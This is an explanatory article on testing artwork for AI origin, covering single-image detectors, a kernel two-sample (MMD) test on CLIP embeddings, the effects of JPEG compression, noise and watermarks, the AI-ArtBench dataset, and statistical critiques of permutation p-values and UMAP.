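# Testing artwork for AI origin after compression, noise and watermarking

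## What is examined when artwork is tested for AI origin

Testing artwork for AI origin means determining from an image file whether a person or an image generator made the work. An image generator is a program, such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, that produces pictures from a written prompt. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) lists those with a stake in the answer: buyers who pay extra for human work, publishers and contests that ban generated images, and companies that want copyright, which the US Copyright Office grants only for human contributions. People often cannot tell by looking closely at the picture. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a Midjourney image that won the digital arts category at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, where one judge later admitted not realising that AI had generated it. In 2025 an entry that used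 generative AI passed a multi-stage review that included detection software and won a prize in an international illustration contest before it was withdrawn.

Suppose a contest judge has 30 images that an entrant presents as one artist's paintings. The files were sent through a messaging app that shrank them and saved them again as JPEGs. They contain no record of how the images were made.

### One image or a body of work

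The judge may want to know whether a particular image among the 30 came from a generator, or whether the 30 as a group come from the same source as a reference set, such as 30 earlier paintings whose creation a gallery documented. People confuse these questions, but they need different tools.

A single-image detector is a program that scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated. Somebody then has to turn the score into a verdict. Ha and colleagues counted scores below 40% as human and above 60% as AI, and left out the few in between. Most detectors learn from labelled examples, so their accuracy depends on which examples they were trained on. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on art from older generators and found that they misclassified many images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 as human-made.

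The semantic distribution test proposed by Mukherjee and Chang examines a body of work by comparing it with a second set of images. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that images similar in content and style have embeddings close together. The test then estimates the distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, and how likely a gap that large would be by chance. It needs no training on labelled AI images, and Mukherjee and Chang report that 5 to 10 images per set are often enough.

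The test shows only that the two sets differ, not that a machine made either of them. Work by two human painters also differs. In Mukherjee and Chang's measurements, Art Nouveau is about as far from ukiyo-e, the Japanese print tradition, as human art is from Stable Diffusion's. The result is therefore only as informative as the reference set. It also depends on the bulk of the set being tested, so an entrant who painted 27 works and generated three might well pass. Only an image-by-image check would have a chance of finding the three.

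### Traces in the pixels, and content or style

*Learning to Falsify* (2026) describes the field as usually divided into methods that model low-level artifacts in the image and methods that model its high-level semantics.

Low-level traces are statistical irregularities in the pixels, mostly invisible to the eye. Many come from upsampling. A generator typically works on a small grid of numbers and enlarges it into a picture, and the enlarging filters leave regular patterns. *INSIGHT* (2025) reports that researchers found checkerboard patterns of this kind in images from generative adversarial networks, the leading type of generator until about 2021. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, shows the checkerboard patterns as spikes. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it step by step. According to Thakur and colleagues,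 they sometimes leave similar but fainter traces.

An embedding is meant to capture an image's content and style. It usually comes from CLIP, a network whose original version was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training pulls the embedding of each image towards that of its caption. Captions mention things like castles and watercolour but hardly ever compression settings, so embeddings are expected to survive file damage. A watercolour of a castle is still one after a messaging app has degraded the file, whereas a checkerboard pattern a few grey levels deep is the sort of detail that compression removes.

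This division is independent of the one between single images and sets. Thakur and colleagues trained detectors that score images one at a time, and the best of them uses CLIP embeddings.

Some evidence supports the expectation. In *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Khan and Jion (2025) trained detectors on clean photographs and generated photo-style images, then compressed the test images. The accuracy of a convolutional network with a filter that amplifies fine detail fell from 93.3% to 61.5%. The accuracy of a vision transformer, an architecture that relates distant parts of an image to one another, fell only from 92.9% to 88.4%. They attribute the transformer's smaller drop to its use of semantic patterns. That is plausible, but the experiment compared two architectures without isolating the cues they used, and the transformer also had the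 fine-detail filter. Compression did little harm to accuracy on their small set of 973 art images.

Some low-level traces survive compression. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that passed real images through Stable Diffusion's decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into pixels, and then compressed the results. An anomalous rise at the finest level of detail was weaker at JPEG quality 60 but still visible.

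Embeddings also record traces of the formats, resizings and compressions an image has passed through. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 embedding networks in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. From the embeddings of CLIP-type networks, a simple classifier could identify which of six JPEG settings an image had gone through with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Invisible Shortcuts*. Subject and camera are correlated in the training data. For example, pictures with football captions tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera traces therefore help a network match images to captions, even though no caption mentions them. They also find that this sensitivity partly explains why some embedding networks are so good at spotting generated images, so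 an embedding-based verdict may not rest on content and style alone.

If the judge's 30 entries went through a messaging app and the gallery's reference images did not, the two sets differ in file history regardless of who painted the works.

### Compression, noise and four kinds of mark

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most, because viewers are least likely to notice their loss, and it usually also stores colour at reduced resolution. A quality setting, commonly on a scale up to 100, controls how heavily it rounds. The loss is permanent, so the damage remains even if the image is later saved in a lossless format.

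Gaussian noise adds a random positive or negative amount to every pixel value. The amounts are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so small changes are more common than large ones. The picture turns grainy, but its average brightness stays about the same. Ha and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.025, which is roughly 6 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

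"Watermark" causes more trouble, because people use the word for several different things and confuse it with at least one more:

- A visible overlay is a signature, logo or grid on top of the picture. Ha and colleagues cropped signatures and overlays out of their human artworks, since many artists add them, many generated images lack them, and they could give the answer away.
- An invisible mark added afterwards is a faint signal that software hides in a finished image, often to assert ownership. Anyone can add one to a painting or to a generated picture.
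- A mark made during generation is a hidden signal that the generator builds into the image as it produces it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, give Google's SynthID as an example. Of the marks listed here it is the only one that directly indicates a machine origin.
- A protective cloak such as Glaze carries no message at all. Artists apply it to their own work so that a generator trained on the work will learn the wrong style. It makes changes too slight for the eye that shift the image's style as a neural network represents it.

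The meaning of a claim that a method "survives watermarking" depends on the watermark tested. Mukherjee and Chang describe theirs as a grid laid over the image. A good result with that grid is little evidence that their test would withstand Glaze, which is designed to move an image in the kind of space where the test takes its measurements.

### Errors, p-values and stress tests

For a single-image detector, a false positive is a human work that it labels AI. If it flags 6 of 200 human paintings, its false positive rate is 3%. A false negative is a generated image that it fails to flag. If it misses 10 of 100 generated images, its false negative rate is 10%. Thakur and colleagues point out that the acceptable balance between the two errors depends on the use, and that attributing art may require a very low false positive rate because a wrong label harms the artist.

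Even a low false positive rate can make a false alarm likely across a portfolio. If a detector with a 3% false positive rate checked 30 human-made paintings, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Errors on one painter's work are unlikely to be independent, because whatever causes one error may cause others, so most painters would probably get no flags and a few would get several.

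In the semantic distribution test, a "false positive" is instead a finding that two sets differ when they came from the same source. The p-value is used to control how often this happens. Suppose the judge pools the 30 entries with 30 reference works, shuffles the labels "entry" and "reference" 999 times, and recomputes the distance after each shuffle. If 4 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. A distance that large would be rare if the labels made no difference. Mukherjee and Chang call two sets different when the p-value is below 0.01. A p-value of 0.005 does not mean there is a 99.5% chance that the entrant cheated, and a high p-value does not show that the sources are the same, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

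AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks images. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI image scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two AI images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two human images score 0.7 and 0.2, the AI image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. If compression then halves every score, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a detector that flags anything above 0.5 no longer flags any of the images. This is why Khan and Jion kept their thresholds fixed while they damaged the images. Their AUROC figures also give a reason not to rely on the exact size of the collapse in accuracy they report, because the convolutional network scored 0.982 on clean photographs in the single run that produced those accuracies, while the same type of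 network averaged 0.759 over three runs.

A stress test alters the artwork by increasing amounts and records whether the verdict changes. For example, comparing 200 human paintings with noisy copies at four increasing noise levels might give p-values of 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.004. With a threshold of 0.01, the test detects a difference only at the highest noise level. That result is correct about the files differing, but it is a false alarm about origin because the same people painted both sets.

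### The AI-ArtBench dataset

Much of the evidence on artwork comes from one collection, AI-ArtBench, which Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ArtBrain*. It holds 185,015 images in ten styles. Nine are Western (Renaissance, Baroque, Romanticism, Realism, Impressionism, Post-Impressionism, Art Nouveau, Expressionism and Surrealism) and the tenth is ukiyo-e. The 60,000 human works come from an earlier collection, ArtBench-10, which *The ArtBench Dataset* (2022) describes as mainly paintings from the 14th to the 21st century, with some murals and sculptures. The other 125,015 images are AI-generated, split almost evenly between Latent Diffusion and its successor Stable Diffusion 2.1, both now several generations old.

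Two features of the collection could affect any test that uses it. The human and Latent Diffusion images measure 256 by 256 pixels and the Stable Diffusion images 768 by 768, so file history already differs between some of the groups. The prompts also named only a style, using the template "A painting in [style] art style". Mukherjee and Chang describe the prompts as based on the human artworks, but Rammuni Silva and colleagues report using that one template throughout. The human works therefore show subjects painters chose over seven centuries, while the generated works show the generator's default subjects, so an embedding could separate the two partly by subject matter. Thakur and colleagues tried to remove this difference in their own test set by deriving a prompt from each of 10,000 human works.

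AI-ArtBench is also the source of a figure that later papers repeat, that people can tell its AI images from human art only about 58% of the time. Rammuni Silva and colleagues gave 50 participants up to 20 minutes to sort 25 human works from 25 Stable Diffusion images, a test on which guessing would score 50%. Their abstract gives the accuracy as approximately 58%, but the body of the paper gives 53.8%. The lower number looks right, because averaging the accuracies reported for participants grouped by knowledge of art and of AI also gives about 54%.

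Either figure describes a small group, mostly novices and beginners. Mukherjee and Chang argue that experts do no better, and cite the two contests. Ha and colleagues ran a larger test on different images, with 177 crowdworkers, 3,803 professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images. The crowdworkers generally could not tell human art from AI images. The professionals did much better, and the 13 experts did better still, although they tended to mistake clumsy human work for AI images.

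## Testing whether two sets of artworks come from the same source

Mukherjee and Chang built their test for a question in intellectual property law: is a generator's output, taken as a body, distinguishable from human art, or does the generator merely replay what it learned from? They knew the origin of every image they tested. The contest judge does not, and so borrows the procedure for a different purpose. On artwork it runs as follows:

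1. Convert each image into a CLIP embedding of 1,024 numbers.
2. Reduce the 1,024 numbers to 64 with a program called UMAP.
3. Score how similar each pair of works is, using a Gaussian kernel.
4. Combine the scores into an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD².
5. Shuffle the set labels 500 times, and call the sets different if the p-value is below 0.01.

### Reducing the embeddings with UMAP

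UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is best known for drawing complicated data as a flat map. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays the points out in fewer dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen points apart. Mukherjee and Chang give two reasons for using it. Compression or a watermark may shift a raw embedding out of proportion to the change in the picture, and points in 1,024 dimensions are so sparse that distances between them become less reliable.

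The drawback is that UMAP changes the distances CLIP produced. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) derived what UMAP optimises in practice and found that it pushes points apart far more weakly than its published formula implies. As a result, it discards most information beyond which points are neighbours. In one demonstration, they used UMAP to produce a two-dimensional layout of 1,000 points scattered over a flat ring. The points were already two-dimensional, so nothing needed to be reduced, but UMAP made the ring almost as thin as a line.

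Both sets have to go through UMAP together. Mukherjee and Chang note that fitting it to each set separately would give each its own layout and inflate the difference between them. They also note that the number of dimensions after reduction must be smaller than the number of images. The published setting of 64 dimensions therefore needs at least 33 images per set, but the judge has only 30 entries and 30 reference works. Mukherjee and Chang could test small sets of images because they reduced their whole collection of 7,500 at once and stored the result. The judge would have to add a background collection, choose fewer dimensions or skip UMAP.

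### Kernel and distance

A kernel turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between embeddings a and b. Identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how fast it falls. Mukherjee and Chang set σ to the median distance between all pairs of works in the two sets combined. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) describes this rule, the median heuristic, as a reasonable default when the spread of the data is unknown.

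Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, defined the maximum mean discrepancy through functions. Take every function that the kernel can build, up to a fixed size, and compare its average value under one distribution with its average under the other. The largest gap is the MMD. Its square is easier to compute, because it reduces to averages of similarity scores. For m works x in one set and n works y in the other, the estimate is

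MMD² = (1 / m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run over all ordered pairs of different works within a set, and the last runs over all pairs with one work from each set. So MMD² is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the same formula and calls it the minimum-variance unbiased estimate. An unbiased estimate is correct on average at any sample size, so this one can be slightly negative when the two sets share a source and the true value is zero.

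Suppose each artwork were a single number, with X = {0, 1} and Y = {3, 4}. The six distances between pairs are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Setting σ to their median, 2.5, gives 2σ² = 12.5. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give similarities of 0.923, 0.726, 0.487 and 0.278. Each set contains one pair, with a similarity of 0.923. The four distances between the sets are 2, 3, 3 and 4, with an average similarity of 0.494. MMD² is therefore 0.923 + 0.923 − 2 × 0.494, or about 0.857. Regrouping the same four numbers as X = {0, 3} and Y = {1, 4} would give an MMD² of −0.45.

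Moving Y much further away, to {100, 101}, lowers MMD² to 0.793. The median distance grows with the gap, which widens the kernel, so it assigns a higher similarity to points at any given distance. Two tight, well-separated clumps of equal size give about 2 × (1 − e^(−1/2)), or 0.79, however far apart they are. With this bandwidth rule, MMD² mostly measures how cleanly two sets separate relative to their own spread, and it is a poor measure of how far apart they are once they have separated.

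### The p-value and the smallest usable set

Statisticians call the label shuffling a permutation test. If b of R shuffles give an MMD² at least as large as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why each +1 is needed. The simpler fraction b / R can equal zero, which no permutation test can justify, and it usually produces more false positives than the threshold should allow. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the corrected formula is exact when all the shuffles give different arrangements and none is equivalent to the original. When shuffles can repeat, as they usually can in practice, Phipson and Smyth show that the formula is slightly conservative. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.002, and a verdict of "different" requires b to be 4 or less.

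The number of works also limits how small the p-value can be, and extra shuffles cannot remove this limit. In the toy case, there are only six ways to divide four numbers into two labelled pairs. The real division and its mirror image, with the labels X and Y swapped, both give the largest MMD², so the exact p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. That is too high to count as evidence that the sets come from different sources, even though they do not overlap at all.

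Phipson and Smyth give the general count for two equal groups, which determines the floor. The last column below, calculated from the procedure's settings, gives the chance that 500 random shuffles yield a p-value below 0.01 when two sets separate perfectly. In that case, only the real division and its mirror image reach the top value.

| Works per set | Ways to divide them | Smallest exact p-value | Chance of rejection with perfect separation |
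|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.100 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 64% |
| 6 | 924 | 2/924 = 0.002 | 99.5% |

With four works per set, the test can essentially never reject at the 0.01 level, whatever the works look like. It needs at least five works per set before it can reject reliably enough to be useful, and at least six before it can reject almost every time.

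This affects how to interpret the sample sizes that Mukherjee and Chang report. They first tried the test on handwritten digits, a standard collection in which the right answer is known. In 100 trials comparing 0s with 7s, the Gaussian kernel rejected 68% of the time with five images per set, 98% with six and 100% with seven or more. The steep rise from five to six is almost exactly what one would expect from the counting if the sets separate completely. A simpler linear kernel rejected 86% of the time with five images, which is more than the counting allows. Rounding errors could explain the excess by breaking the exact tie between a division and its mirror image, but this is a guess.

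A reported minimum of five or six images is thus close to the smallest number with which the test could ever reject the hypothesis that both sets come from the same source. This indicates that the sets in the experiment hardly overlapped. A harder comparison, such as a painter against a careful imitation of that painter, may need more images.

### Results on undamaged files

For the main experiment on art, Mukherjee and Chang took 250 images per style from each of three sources in AI-ArtBench: human artists, Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion. They compared the sources within each of the ten styles so that differences between styles, such as Baroque and Surrealism, would not be mistaken for differences between human and AI art.

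The test separated human from generated art in all ten styles, for both generators. MMD² between human works and Stable Diffusion's ranged from 0.788 for Art Nouveau to 0.876 for Expressionism. In repeated trials with small random samples, six images per set were enough for a 95% rejection rate for Stable Diffusion in most styles, and seven were enough in all ten. For Latent Diffusion, the test needed six to ten images per set, so that generator's images overlap somewhat more with human work.

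The rejections persisted with a linear kernel, with half or double the bandwidth, and with dimensions ranging from 5 up to CLIP's full 1,024, although some of these variants needed up to 17 images per set. Mukherjee and Chang also repeated the comparisons using two alternatives to CLIP: DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity, and the compressed representation in which Stable Diffusion builds images. All 90 comparisons, across three embeddings, ten styles and three pairs of sources, were significant.

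They also ran 30 negative controls, each comparing two random halves of the same source and style, and none was significant. This is reassuring about the software, but it is limited evidence because 30 passes in a row would happen about 21% of the time even if the true false positive rate were 5%. More importantly, two random halves of one collection always share a source, so the permutation test will produce false positives at roughly its nominal rate. A more demanding control would compare two collections of human art that different people assembled separately, as an examiner would have to do in a real case.

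Part of the measured gap between human and generated art may also come from AI-ArtBench's built-in differences in subject matter and file history.

An earlier version of the study, *Charting the Parrot's Song* (Mukherjee and Chang, April 2025), also separated human art from both generators. It used the raw 1,024-number embeddings without UMAP, pooled all the styles, and compared 400 images per source. Seven images per set were enough for Stable Diffusion and ten for Latent Diffusion. That version computed p-values without the +1 and reported p < 0.0001 from 2,500 shuffles, but the smallest p-value that 2,500 shuffles can support is 1/2,501, or about 0.0004. The 2026 version corrected the formula, which doesn't change the conclusion because the distances are so large.

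### Newer generators and Monet's water lilies

Mukherjee and Chang found that the test more easily distinguished AI art from human art as generators improved. They added three later models from what they treat as the Stable Diffusion lineage: SDXL (July 2023), FLUX (August 2024) and FLUX-Krea (July 2025), a variant of FLUX tuned for artistic looks. With the styles pooled, MMD² from human art rose from 0.078 for Latent Diffusion to 0.125 for Stable Diffusion, 0.126 for SDXL, 0.167 for FLUX and 0.169 for FLUX-Krea.

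Mukherjee and Chang then repeated the comparison with a single artist. They collected 200 authenticated paintings from Claude Monet's Water Lilies series and had each of the five models generate 200 images from one prompt for an oil painting of water lilies in Monet's style. This removes most of the difference in subject that complicates AI-ArtBench. The distances were larger than in the pooled comparison: 0.181 for Latent Diffusion, 0.375 for Stable Diffusion, 0.396 for SDXL, 0.545 for FLUX and 0.501 for FLUX-Krea. The drop from FLUX to FLUX-Krea is statistically reliable, and they attribute it to FLUX-Krea's artistic tuning. Comparisons of random halves from the same source again showed no difference.

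A tendency towards photorealism may explain why better generators drift away from human painting. Mukherjee and Chang observe that the later models have lost the blocky textures of the early ones, but their "paintings" often resemble photographs or 3D renders. Lack of variety may also contribute. If a newer model answers the same prompt with 200 very similar pictures, the average similarity within its set rises, which raises MMD² even if each picture is a better imitation of Monet than before. The experiment does not separate these causes.

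The trend is encouraging for the test, but it covers only one family of models, up to July 2025, with plain prompts. Someone trying to pass off generated images as a particular painter's work would put more effort into the prompt or train a model on that painter.

### Two figures for one comparison

Mukherjee and Chang's 2026 study gives two very different figures for what looks like the same quantity, the mean distance between human and Stable Diffusion works within a style. The figure is 0.837 in the main analysis but 0.235 for CLIP in the comparison of three embeddings. The other published figures help narrow down the cause.

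| Analysis | Human vs Stable Diffusion | Human vs Latent Diffusion | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, styles pooled | 0.113 | 0.081 | no |
| January 2026, series of generators, styles pooled | 0.125 | 0.078 | not specified |
| January 2026, series of generators, mean of ten styles | 0.23 | 0.16 | not specified |
| January 2026, comparison of embeddings, mean of ten styles | 0.235 | 0.163 | not specified |
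| January 2026, main analysis, mean of ten styles | 0.837 | 0.775 | yes, to 64 dimensions |

UMAP is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference from the numbers. The pooled figures from 2026 are close to those from 2025, which were computed without UMAP. This suggests that the analysis of the series of generators also used raw embeddings. The within-style means from that series match the 0.235 and 0.163 of the embedding comparison almost exactly. Only the main analysis differs, and it is the one whose description specifies UMAP. The difference is also in the expected direction. If UMAP contracts each group into a tight clump, as Damrich and Hamprecht's ring suggests, MMD² should move towards 0.79, the value that any two tight clumps produce. All ten styles in the main analysis lie between 0.788 and 0.876.

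Some evidence counts against this. Mukherjee and Chang say they apply UMAP in their empirical analyses and list no exceptions. On handwritten digits, they found that reducing the embeddings to 20 or more dimensions barely changed MMD². But those embeddings came from a network trained to tell digits apart, so the digits probably already formed tight clumps that UMAP could contract little further. Damrich and Hamprecht's demonstrations were in two dimensions, not 64. Running the main analysis with and without UMAP would settle the question.

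Sample size can't be the cause, because the estimate is unbiased. This also casts doubt on Mukherjee and Chang's explanation that the within-style figures exceed the pooled ones because smaller samples give higher estimates. A more plausible reason is that works in one style resemble each other more, so the same gap between human and AI works is larger relative to the spread.

They also prove that if approximating the embeddings changes no similarity score by more than ε, MMD² changes by at most 4ε. An error of 0.01 in the scores therefore changes MMD² by at most 0.04. The theorem is correct, but it shows that the approximation does little harm only if ε is small. If UMAP accounts for the gap between 0.235 and 0.837, it must have changed some scores by at least 0.15.

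The sets still differ, with or without UMAP. But 0.837 is not a reliable measure of how much human and machine art differ. Comparing it with the distance between Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e is also less informative, because any two cleanly separated groups would give similar values.

### What a rejection means

Suppose the judge runs the test on the 30 entries and 30 documented paintings and gets p = 0.002. The judge can conclude that the two sets, as the embeddings represent them, probably came from different sources, but not that a machine made the entries. The same p-value could arise because the entrant switched from landscapes to portraits or changed style since the documented works, or because the gallery photographed its paintings under different lights.

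The judge would learn more by adding a second reference set of AI-generated imitations of the artist's work. Entries that differ from the documented paintings but not from the imitations would look suspicious. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a common source, particularly with 30 works. The entrant may also have used a generator that the judge did not try.

A high p-value doesn't rule out generated works either, because a few of them in a portfolio can easily escape notice. Mukherjee and Chang treat a generator's output as a mixture of new images and copies of its training data, and the same algebra applies to a portfolio that is only partly generated. If a share ε of the entries is generated and the rest comes from the same source as the reference works, then with a fixed bandwidth the true MMD² is ε² times its value for a fully generated set. If that value is 0.235,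 MMD² falls to about 0.06 when half the entries are generated and to about 0.002 when three of the 30 are.

A value that small would be indistinguishable from noise. In Mukherjee and Chang's April 2025 controls, with 400 images per set, chance alone produced values as high as 0.0005. This noise is roughly inversely proportional to set size, so with 30 images per set, chance alone should produce values several times larger than 0.002.

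Selection can also skew the comparison. Mukherjee and Chang warn that parties to a lawsuit may pick prompts or outputs to do this, and they call for strict sampling rules. A contest has no such rules, so an entrant could generate 300 images and submit the 30 that look most like earlier paintings, which would reduce the measured distance between the two sets.

### Several works by one artist, or from one prompt

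Phipson and Smyth state that, under the hypothesis being tested, the observations must be independent draws from one distribution. Otherwise, the test may wrongly separate sets from the same source more than 1% of the time. Artworks often aren't independent, because paintings by one person resemble each other, as do images from one prompt. Shuffling the works individually ignores this resemblance.

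Suppose an examiner wants to know whether two sets of landscapes come from the same art school. One set holds ten works by each of three students, and the other holds ten works by each of three different students. All six students were picked at random from the school, so the two sets do come from the same source. But each student has a recognisable style, and no student appears in both sets. Nearly every shuffled division puts works by all six students on both sides, which makes the two sides look alike. The real MMD² is therefore large compared with the shuffled values, and the test is likely to report a difference far more often than 1% of the time. Adding more works by the same six students makes this false alarm more likely.

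The remedy is to shuffle students instead of single works, keeping each student's works together. Six students can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if there are 60 paintings. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least five students per set, just as it requires at least five works per set when the works are independent.

The same applies to prompts. If the claim is about the generator in general, 30 images from three prompts are closer to three observations than to 30. Images made from fresh random starting points do count separately if the claim is only about what one prompt produces. The Monet experiment is sound on that narrower reading. It shows that each model's images for one prompt differ from Monet's water lilies, but not whether its images for other prompts would.

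This problem could not have shown up in the 30 negative controls, because splitting a collection at random tends to put each artist's works on both sides. For the contest judge, who is asking about a single artist, series of related works would cause the problem. If ten of the 30 reference works are studies of one harbour, painted in the same week, they should move together in every shuffle.

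## Deciding which changes to an image the test should flag

The permutation test shows whether two sets of images differ by more than chance would explain. The examiner still has to decide which differences should count, because a file can change a lot while the artwork stays the same. Mukherjee and Chang compare human artworks with copies altered by perturbations, which are changes made to an image file after the work is finished, such as compression, added noise or a watermark. They hold that a robust test should find no difference between the originals and the copies "unless the perturbation destroys the underlying artistic content".

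This criterion covers only false alarms. A program that always returned "no difference" would meet it, so the examiner also has to check that the test can still distinguish between different sources after the same damage.

The criterion is also hard for a test to fail unless someone decides beforehand what counts as destroying the content. If the test starts flagging copies at a certain noise level, its defenders can reply that noise that strong must have destroyed something. To prevent this, an examiner could show people the damaged images before running the test, and count a flag as a false alarm if they can still name the image's subject, medium and style.

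### Seven changes, from compression to a new style

The table applies the criterion to seven changes, roughly in order of how much they alter the picture.

| Change | What a semantic test should do | Where people could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mild JPEG compression | Ignore it | Hardly anywhere, though an etching may lose fine lines |
| Heavy noise | Ignore it until viewers can no longer recognise the subject, medium or style | Whether smooth paint is part of the content |
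| Visible overlay | Ignore a small logo, flag a grid that hides the picture | Whether the artist's own signature belongs to the work |
| Crop | Ignore a trimmed border, flag the loss of a main figure | How much of a work lies in its composition |
| Recolouring | Ignore a slight colour cast from the camera, flag a blue scene turned orange | Whether removing yellowed varnish restores the content or changes it |
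| Repainting | Flag it if it covers much of the picture | Whether careful restoration counts |
| Change of style | Flag it | Whether a software filter makes a new work |

One limit can't suit all art. A picture built from separate dabs of paint can tolerate heavy noise that ruins smoothly blended skin. Mukherjee and Chang's test began to flag noise sooner on Renaissance paintings than on Post-Impressionist ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

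The criterion can also mislead the contest judge, because it concerns changes in content and style, and the judge wants to know who or what made the image. If an entrant ran their own painting through a filter that imitates ukiyo-e prints, the test should flag the result under this criterion, even though a person painted the picture. The test should also pass a generator's near-exact copy of a documented painting, although a machine made it. A test that meets the criterion measures content and style well, but the judge still needs a reason to think they reveal the maker.

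### Why enough images will expose almost any change

Mukherjee and Chang's theory conflicts with their criterion. Their Proposition 1 relies on an injective embedding, which never gives two different images the same list of numbers, and a characteristic kernel, which produces an MMD of zero only when two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel, which compares only averages, is not.

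If the embedding is injective and the kernel is characteristic, the true MMD is provably zero only when the two distributions of images are identical. Since no two images share an embedding, different distributions of images produce different distributions of embeddings. Because the kernel is characteristic, the MMD between those embedding distributions is greater than zero.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that real embeddings easily meet the condition. An embedding of 1,024 numbers can take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ values, so two visibly different works will practically never receive the same one. But a painting's original file and its JPEG copy are also different images. If their embeddings differ even slightly, the true MMD between original and compressed works will generally be above zero, and the test will detect the difference with a large enough sample. A change goes undetected however large the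 sample only if it leaves the distribution of images unchanged, as some watermarks added during generation are designed to do.

An embedding that completely ignored compression would give an image and its compressed copy the same numbers, so it would not be injective and Proposition 1 would not apply. A test therefore cannot detect every difference between images and also ignore compression. CLIP appears to be sensitive to compression, since Ramos and colleagues could identify an image's JPEG setting from its embedding.

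The problem is familiar outside art. Law, Yau and Sejdinovic (2017), in *Testing and Learning on Distributions with Symmetric Noise Invariance*, point out that tests on large samples detect trivial differences, such as a slight difference in the calibration of two instruments. Similarly, Liu and Briol (2024) argue that no statistical model is exactly right, so any model fails an exact test given enough data, and it is more useful to ask whether the model is good enough for the task.

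Robustness therefore depends on how large a perturbation's effect is and how many images the examiner has. Suppose compressing one of two sets from the same source creates a true MMD² of 0.002. With 30 images per set, an effect that small would be indistinguishable from chance variation, just as three generated entries among 30 would be. With 400 per set, the same compression effect would be four times the largest value that chance produced in Mukherjee and Chang's April 2025 controls, and the test would probably flag it. Anyone who reports that a test "survives" compression should also report the number of images.

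### What Proposition 2 guarantees

Proposition 2 is the 4ε bound mentioned earlier, where ε is the largest change that an approximate embedding makes to any similarity score. The factor of four comes from the formula for MMD², in which the average similarity within each of the two sets can shift by ε, and the average between the sets, which counts twice, can contribute 2ε. For the Gaussian kernel, Mukherjee and Chang also express the bound in terms of distances. If no squared distance between two embeddings changes by more than η, MMD² changes by at most 2η/σ², where σ is the bandwidth.

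They describe this as a safety guarantee, but it allows a 1% error in the scores to produce an error of up to 0.04 on a scale that runs to 2. That is more than the distance of 0.027 they measured between Impressionism and Realism. To keep the error below 0.027, ε would have to be less than 0.007.

The proposition compares two ways of embedding the same images, such as full CLIP embeddings and a reduced version. It gives no value of ε for JPEG compression or noise, and nobody can measure ε directly because it is the largest error over every possible pair of images. The bound also applies only to the distance. With enough images, a change in MMD² far smaller than 4ε can still change the verdict by pushing a p-value below 0.01.

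A related bound does apply to damaged copies, and an examiner can estimate it. Let s be the average similarity score between a work and its own altered copy. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD² between the originals and the copies is then at most

2(1 − s)

This holds because, in the space where the kernel measures distance, the squared distance between a work and its copy is 2 − 2k, where k is their similarity. MMD² is the squared distance between the averages of the two sets, so it can't exceed the average squared distance between originals and their copies. If s is 0.99, MMD² is at most 0.02.

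The examiner has to fix the embedding and the bandwidth in advance. A low bound shows that the perturbation did little, but a high one is inconclusive, because individual embeddings may have moved in directions that cancel out across the set.

### Showing that a change is small

Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a high p-value may mean only that the test had too little data. With four works per set, the permutation test would almost certainly pass a stress test that replaced all the paintings with photographs of cars.

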